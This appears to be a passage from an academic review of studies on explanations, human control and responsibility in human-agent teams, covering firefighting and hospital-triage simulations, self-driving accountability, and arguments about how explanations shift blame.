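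|---|---|---|
| a. Exercising control | Seven questions about matters such as time pressure, overview and discomfort | 19% |
| b. Involvement | Factual questions about the fire | 19% |
| c. Understanding the agent | Factual questions about the agent | 39% |
| d. Interaction with the agent | Share of allocations to which the person responded correctly | 10% |
| e. Understanding of responsibility | The two ratings of moral responsibility | 12% |

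They call their method a cascade. It takes the lower of a and b and the lower of c and d, keeps the lower of those two results, and finally compares it with e. This is the same as taking the lowest of all five:

control = min(a, b, c, d, e).

It is reasonable to use the lowest of the five components as the control score. A supervisor who understands the agent perfectly but never has time to override it has little control, and an average would hide this. The disadvantage is that improving any other component leaves the score unchanged. Suppose a supervisor scores 0.7, 0.75, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 on the five components (these numbers are invented). If an explanation of consequences raises d from 0.6 to 0.9, the supervisor responds correctly to nearly every allocation, but the control score remains 0.5.

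Among people who read about consequences, interaction with the agent was the lowest component in only 4% of cases, compared with 10% for people with the bar chart and 16% for people with the basic message. Exercising control was the lowest component more often, in 24% of cases instead of about 16%. A possible reason is that people who take on more difficult decisions probably feel more time pressure and discomfort, which both lower the score for this component. The score can therefore fall when people behave in the way the researchers regard as responsible.

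Understanding the agent was the component that most often limited control scores, and its questions only partly concern allocations. For each agent, four questions tested whether participants remembered which victims it had found and where, while only two were about when the agent keeps a decision or hands it over. A participant could understand the allocations well and still get a low control score for forgetting which office the older woman was in.

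The questions about allocations would also be poorly suited to contrastive explanations. One is about when the agent passes a rescue decision to the participant. The options include a predicted sensitivity above the threshold, which is the general rule, and a temperature above the threshold. A supervisor who had read "If the temperature had been below the safety limit, I would have made this decision myself" might well choose the temperature. That answer would presumably count as wrong, even though the temperature made the difference in the case the agent explained. Researchers would have to rewrite such questions before using this score to test condition-based contrasts.

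The average control scores were 47% with the more autonomous agent and 51% with the cautious one. Each person's score is the lowest of five imperfect measurements, so it tends to be low even if the person does reasonably well on all five. The measurements are also hard to compare, since a middling answer on a questionnaire and half the factual questions right both count as 0.5. For these reasons, the averages shouldn't be read as "about half of full control". The difference between the agents is more informative than the level, but it is small, at four percentage points.

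### Options within a decision, not decision-makers

None of these explanations compared the chosen allocation with the alternative. The lists contrasted the consequences of the options within a decision, such as sending firefighters in or keeping them outside, but did not contrast decision-makers.

Supervisors who see from such a list that a victim could die may still override the agent because they decide that a person should make the choice, but they have to reach that conclusion themselves. The experiment shows that describing the stakes can lead people to step in, but not what they would do after an explanation of why the agent kept the decision.

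The closest evidence on that question, from Wu's experiment, suggests the opposite. People who saw contrastive explanations overrode the robot less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, it could have several causes, but all of them are conjecture.

The difference could come from the content of the messages. A description of a possible death draws attention to what is at stake, while a list of altered values draws attention to the agent's method, and an agent whose method seems careful may seem to need less supervision. Or it could come from how well the agents allocated decisions. Wu's robot allocated nearly every decision sensibly, so people who understood it better had less reason to override it. The more autonomous agent in Verhagen and colleagues' study kept many decisions it should have handed over, so people who paid more attention had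 more reason to override it.

Reading time is another possible explanation. Participants may have let the robot continue because they were still working through a second set of numbers. The lists of consequences also took time to read, but they were probably easier to absorb, because participants didn't have to work out what a possible death meant.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving each participant a condition-based contrast, a list of consequences, or both. It would include one agent that allocates well and one that keeps too much for itself. If the explanation's content matters most, contrasts should reduce overrides of both agents. If the agent's quality matters most, both types of explanation should increase overrides of the poor agent only.

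### Health professionals who had no time to read

Before the firefighting experiment, *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) studied how people under pressure experience control over an agent. It simulated a hospital in a pandemic, where patients arrive quickly and there are too few beds. A person and an agent decide who goes to intensive care, to a general ward or home. Patients get worse while they wait for a decision.

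Seven health professionals each worked alone first and then in three types of team. Each round in which they decided for themselves or got advice had 16 patients. They commented aloud on what they were doing, and the researchers interviewed them about control and explanations. In the first team, the agent only gave advice. In the second, it used dynamic task allocation, as the firefighting agents do. In the third, it decided everything, and the person could only watch and change its rules later.

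The researchers argue that contrastive explanations are ideal for the second team. Such explanations can state why a decision involves moral values when an ordinary one doesn't, and therefore why the agent passed it on. The agent's rule would have been simple to explain this way. If two patients had the same score and only one suitable bed was free, the agent passed both patients to the person. It could therefore have said:

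> "If a second bed had been free, I would have assigned both patients myself."

A condition-based contrast could also have exposed questionable features of the agent's own decisions. Each patient's score started at 1, 2 or 3, depending on how severe their symptoms were. The agent then added or subtracted 0.25 for each of age, profession, gender and family situation, according to priorities that the professional had stated beforehand. Intensive care required a score of at least 2.5. A patient with severe symptoms could therefore end up on the general ward with a score of 2.25 if three of these characteristics counted against them and the fourth had no effect. A supervisor who learned that a patient would have gone to intensive care if they had been younger might well want to reconsider the priority based on age.

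The study can't show whether contrastive explanations of allocations work, because it had no comparison group and most of the professionals hardly read the explanations. In the second team, two professionals found that reviewing an explanation took too long, so they left patients with the agent without looking. One deliberately left patients with the agent so that the patients would get care sooner. When the agent decided everything, one professional said that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients. Yet when the researchers asked afterwards, all the professionals considered the explanations useful or important.

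People most often asked for an explanation when the agent disagreed with their own first judgement. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but it makes people who haven't formed a judgement the least likely to read an explanation. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that although explanations should help people notice when they trust an agent too much, those people see no need to read them.

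Many of the professionals changed their minds when the agent's advice differed from their own opinion. They took the advice to represent what doctors in general would do, and one reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best". In fact, the advice came from the choices of ten people who were not medical experts. In the study's general description of such a team, the agent learns from doctors, so the misunderstanding may not have been the professionals' fault. But they were relying on the agent without knowing whose choices its advice was based on, which mattered a great deal to whether they should.

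### Control that comes too early or too late

Van der Waa and colleagues cite a NATO research group's account of meaningful human control, which requires that people can make informed choices in time to affect what happens. Their own results illustrate why timing matters. The professionals felt in control when they could change a decision immediately. Stating their priorities beforehand did not give them that feeling, although those priorities shaped everything the agent did and some professionals recognised their own values in its decisions.

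Feelings of responsibility followed the same pattern. All seven professionals strongly agreed that they felt responsible for the patients when the agent only advised them (4.58 out of 5). Agreement was slightly lower with dynamic task allocation (4.16), but the difference is too small to mean much with so few people. They felt least responsible when the agent decided everything. In general, they felt responsible for their own decisions but not for the agent's, which is a problem for any arrangement that expects a supervisor to answer for both.

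The three teams always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have contributed to these differences. A technical fault kept one professional out of the round with dynamic task allocation, though the published comments on workload in that round account for seven people. The study is best used to identify what might go wrong, not to estimate how often it does.

One problem with dynamic task allocation was that the two parties' decisions affected each other. If the agent gave the last intensive care bed to one of its own patients, the professional could no longer use it. Most of the professionals felt they had to watch all the patients, including the agent's, and found this exhausting. Explaining one allocation at a time doesn't help much here, because the professional would need to know which of the agent's upcoming decisions could limit their own options. A short warning about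 the last bed might give them more control than a full explanation of every allocation.

For control with delayed effects, van der Waa and colleagues suggest what they call a "consequential" explanation. The agent would describe, perhaps with a simulation, what an instruction will lead to before the person confirms it. For allocations, this could be a consequence-based contrast between two rules. If a fire brigade were considering a threshold of 4.2 for the more autonomous agent, the agent could work out the effect on rescue decisions with a high temperature and a distant victim:

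> "With this threshold, I would pass these decisions to you from 45 minutes before collapse instead of 29."

This information follows directly from the formula, unlike a forecast of what a supervisor would have decided. The brigade could also read it before the fire, when there is time. People who choose a threshold with this information can more reasonably be called responsible for its effects, and might also feel more responsible.

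### Assigning accountability after an accident

Investigators have time to study explanations, which supervisors lack. In *Towards Accountability*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues examined different types of explanation for self-driving cars' behaviour with 101 participants. They wanted explanations of what a car has "seen" and done to help developers and regulators assess its behaviour. This is the driving study in which, according to Winikoff, contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding. However, participants who got them were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss than those who got ordinary answers to "why?".

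This is the most direct evidence that contrastive explanations affect judgements of responsibility. The effect makes sense because people usually decide who is accountable for an accident by asking what would have prevented it, and a contrastive explanation can help them answer that. Suppose a victim died after the more autonomous agent kept a rescue decision with 40 minutes left. An explanation that the agent would have handed over the decision with 29 minutes left draws attention to the threshold, and so to whoever chose it.

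But this result applies only partly to AI allocations. People deciding who is accountable for a collision judge someone else's behaviour, while a supervisor has to judge their own position during the fire. Better judgements in an inquiry would not show that the supervisor had felt or acted more responsibly. The correct answer is also less clear for an allocation, because the developer, the brigade that chose the threshold and the supervisor who did not change the decision could all have prevented the outcome. An explanation that mentions only one of them could mislead an inquiry about the others.

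### Blaming people with little control

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that explanations an algorithm gives after a decision can shift blame in the wrong direction. They describe two ways this could happen.

Explanations could shift blame to the algorithm. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, we blame people in response to the reasons behind what they did, so a system that gives reasons for its decisions looks like something we can blame. It may also seem to act intentionally and to be able to prevent harm, which tends to increase blame. Lima and colleagues cite experiments in which people blame AI systems for harm, but none in which explanations increased that blame, so this part of the argument is a prediction.

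Blame could also shift to the people a decision affects. Advocates of counterfactual explanations recommend them because they help people understand a decision, contest it and get a different result next time. Lima and colleagues reply that this control is often an illusion. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused them a loan because they had too little collateral, they can't do much with this information. But they now appear to understand the system and have some power over it, which makes it easier to hold them responsible for what happens. Developers could use this to escape blame, since they decide what the explanation includes.

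This argument doesn't fully apply to a supervisor, who, unlike a loan applicant, can override the decision with a button. Lima and colleagues treat users of an algorithm separately and leave most of that question to future work, but they note that users may absorb responsibility from developers because users are closest to the harm. The supervisor is in this position. After a death, the brigade could show that the agent had explained its allocation and that the supervisor had not overridden it.

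The experiments partly support this worry. Participants in the firefighting simulation left most of the questionable decisions to the agent, and the health professionals had no time to read the explanations on their screens. In both cases, it would appear from a log that a person had the relevant information and accepted the outcome. But displaying an explanation doesn't establish that anyone met the knowledge condition. Investigators would also have to find out how many seconds the supervisor had to read it and what else they were doing.

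Condition-based contrasts could make the problem worse because they are counterfactual explanations. A supervisor who has read one may seem to know the agent's rule, when they know one fact about it. Wording such as "I would have passed this decision to you" also presents the agent as someone who weighs up when to involve people. Lima and colleagues recommend that explanations should not emphasise the algorithm's role as an agent. A message in that spirit might read:

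> "This decision scored 4.47. Your brigade set the limit for handing over at 5.0, so the robot will decide unless you step in."

This states the same rule, but it names the people who chose the limit and reminds the supervisor that they can act. (It assumes that the brigade really did choose the limit.)

Lima and colleagues also prefer systems that people can understand without a separate explanation, such as linear regression. The firefighting agents use formulas of this kind, so their explanations can at least be accurate. But accurate explanations don't determine who should be responsible. Lima and colleagues want developers to accept responsibility in advance and governments to regulate them strictly, because developers have the most power over these systems and a motive to avoid blame.

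### Explanations as reasons for the supervisor

Kevin Baum, Susanne Mantel, Eva Schmidt and Timo Speith are more hopeful. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), they argue that a system should give people reasons they can use to make a responsible decision of their own. Verhagen and colleagues draw on this paper and on work by Lima and colleagues to argue that explanations should help people meet the knowledge condition for responsibility and should not lead them to hold the AI agent accountable.

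The objection applies only in part to a firefighting agent. Lima and colleagues discuss explanations that arrive after the decision, when the person affected can only react. A firefighting agent can explain an allocation before anyone carries it out, while the supervisor can still reverse it. An explanation at that point can increase a person's real control, not just the appearance of it. People who read about consequences overrode more allocations, which suggests that this is possible.

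The dispute is then about whether supervisors get reasons they can use in the time they have. A condition-based contrast gives the agent's reasons, which may be bad, and a list of consequences doesn't address who should choose. To decide responsibly whether to override the agent, a supervisor would need a reason why one of them is better placed to decide, and none of the explanations in these experiments gave one. Such a reason might be that the supervisor can see whether the stairs are still safe and the agent can't.

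Researchers could test the claim about shifted blame quite easily by describing the same failed rescue to several groups, varying only the explanation the supervisor received and the time available to read it. Participants would divide the blame among the agent, the supervisor, the developer and the brigade that set the threshold. If Lima and colleagues are right, a contrastive explanation should increase the supervisor's share even when the supervisor had only two seconds to read it. Verhagen and colleagues already have some relevant data, since their participants rated their own responsibility and the agent's separately. The published score combines the two ratings, but comparing them separately across the three explanation groups could show whether explanations moved responsibility towards the agent or away from it.
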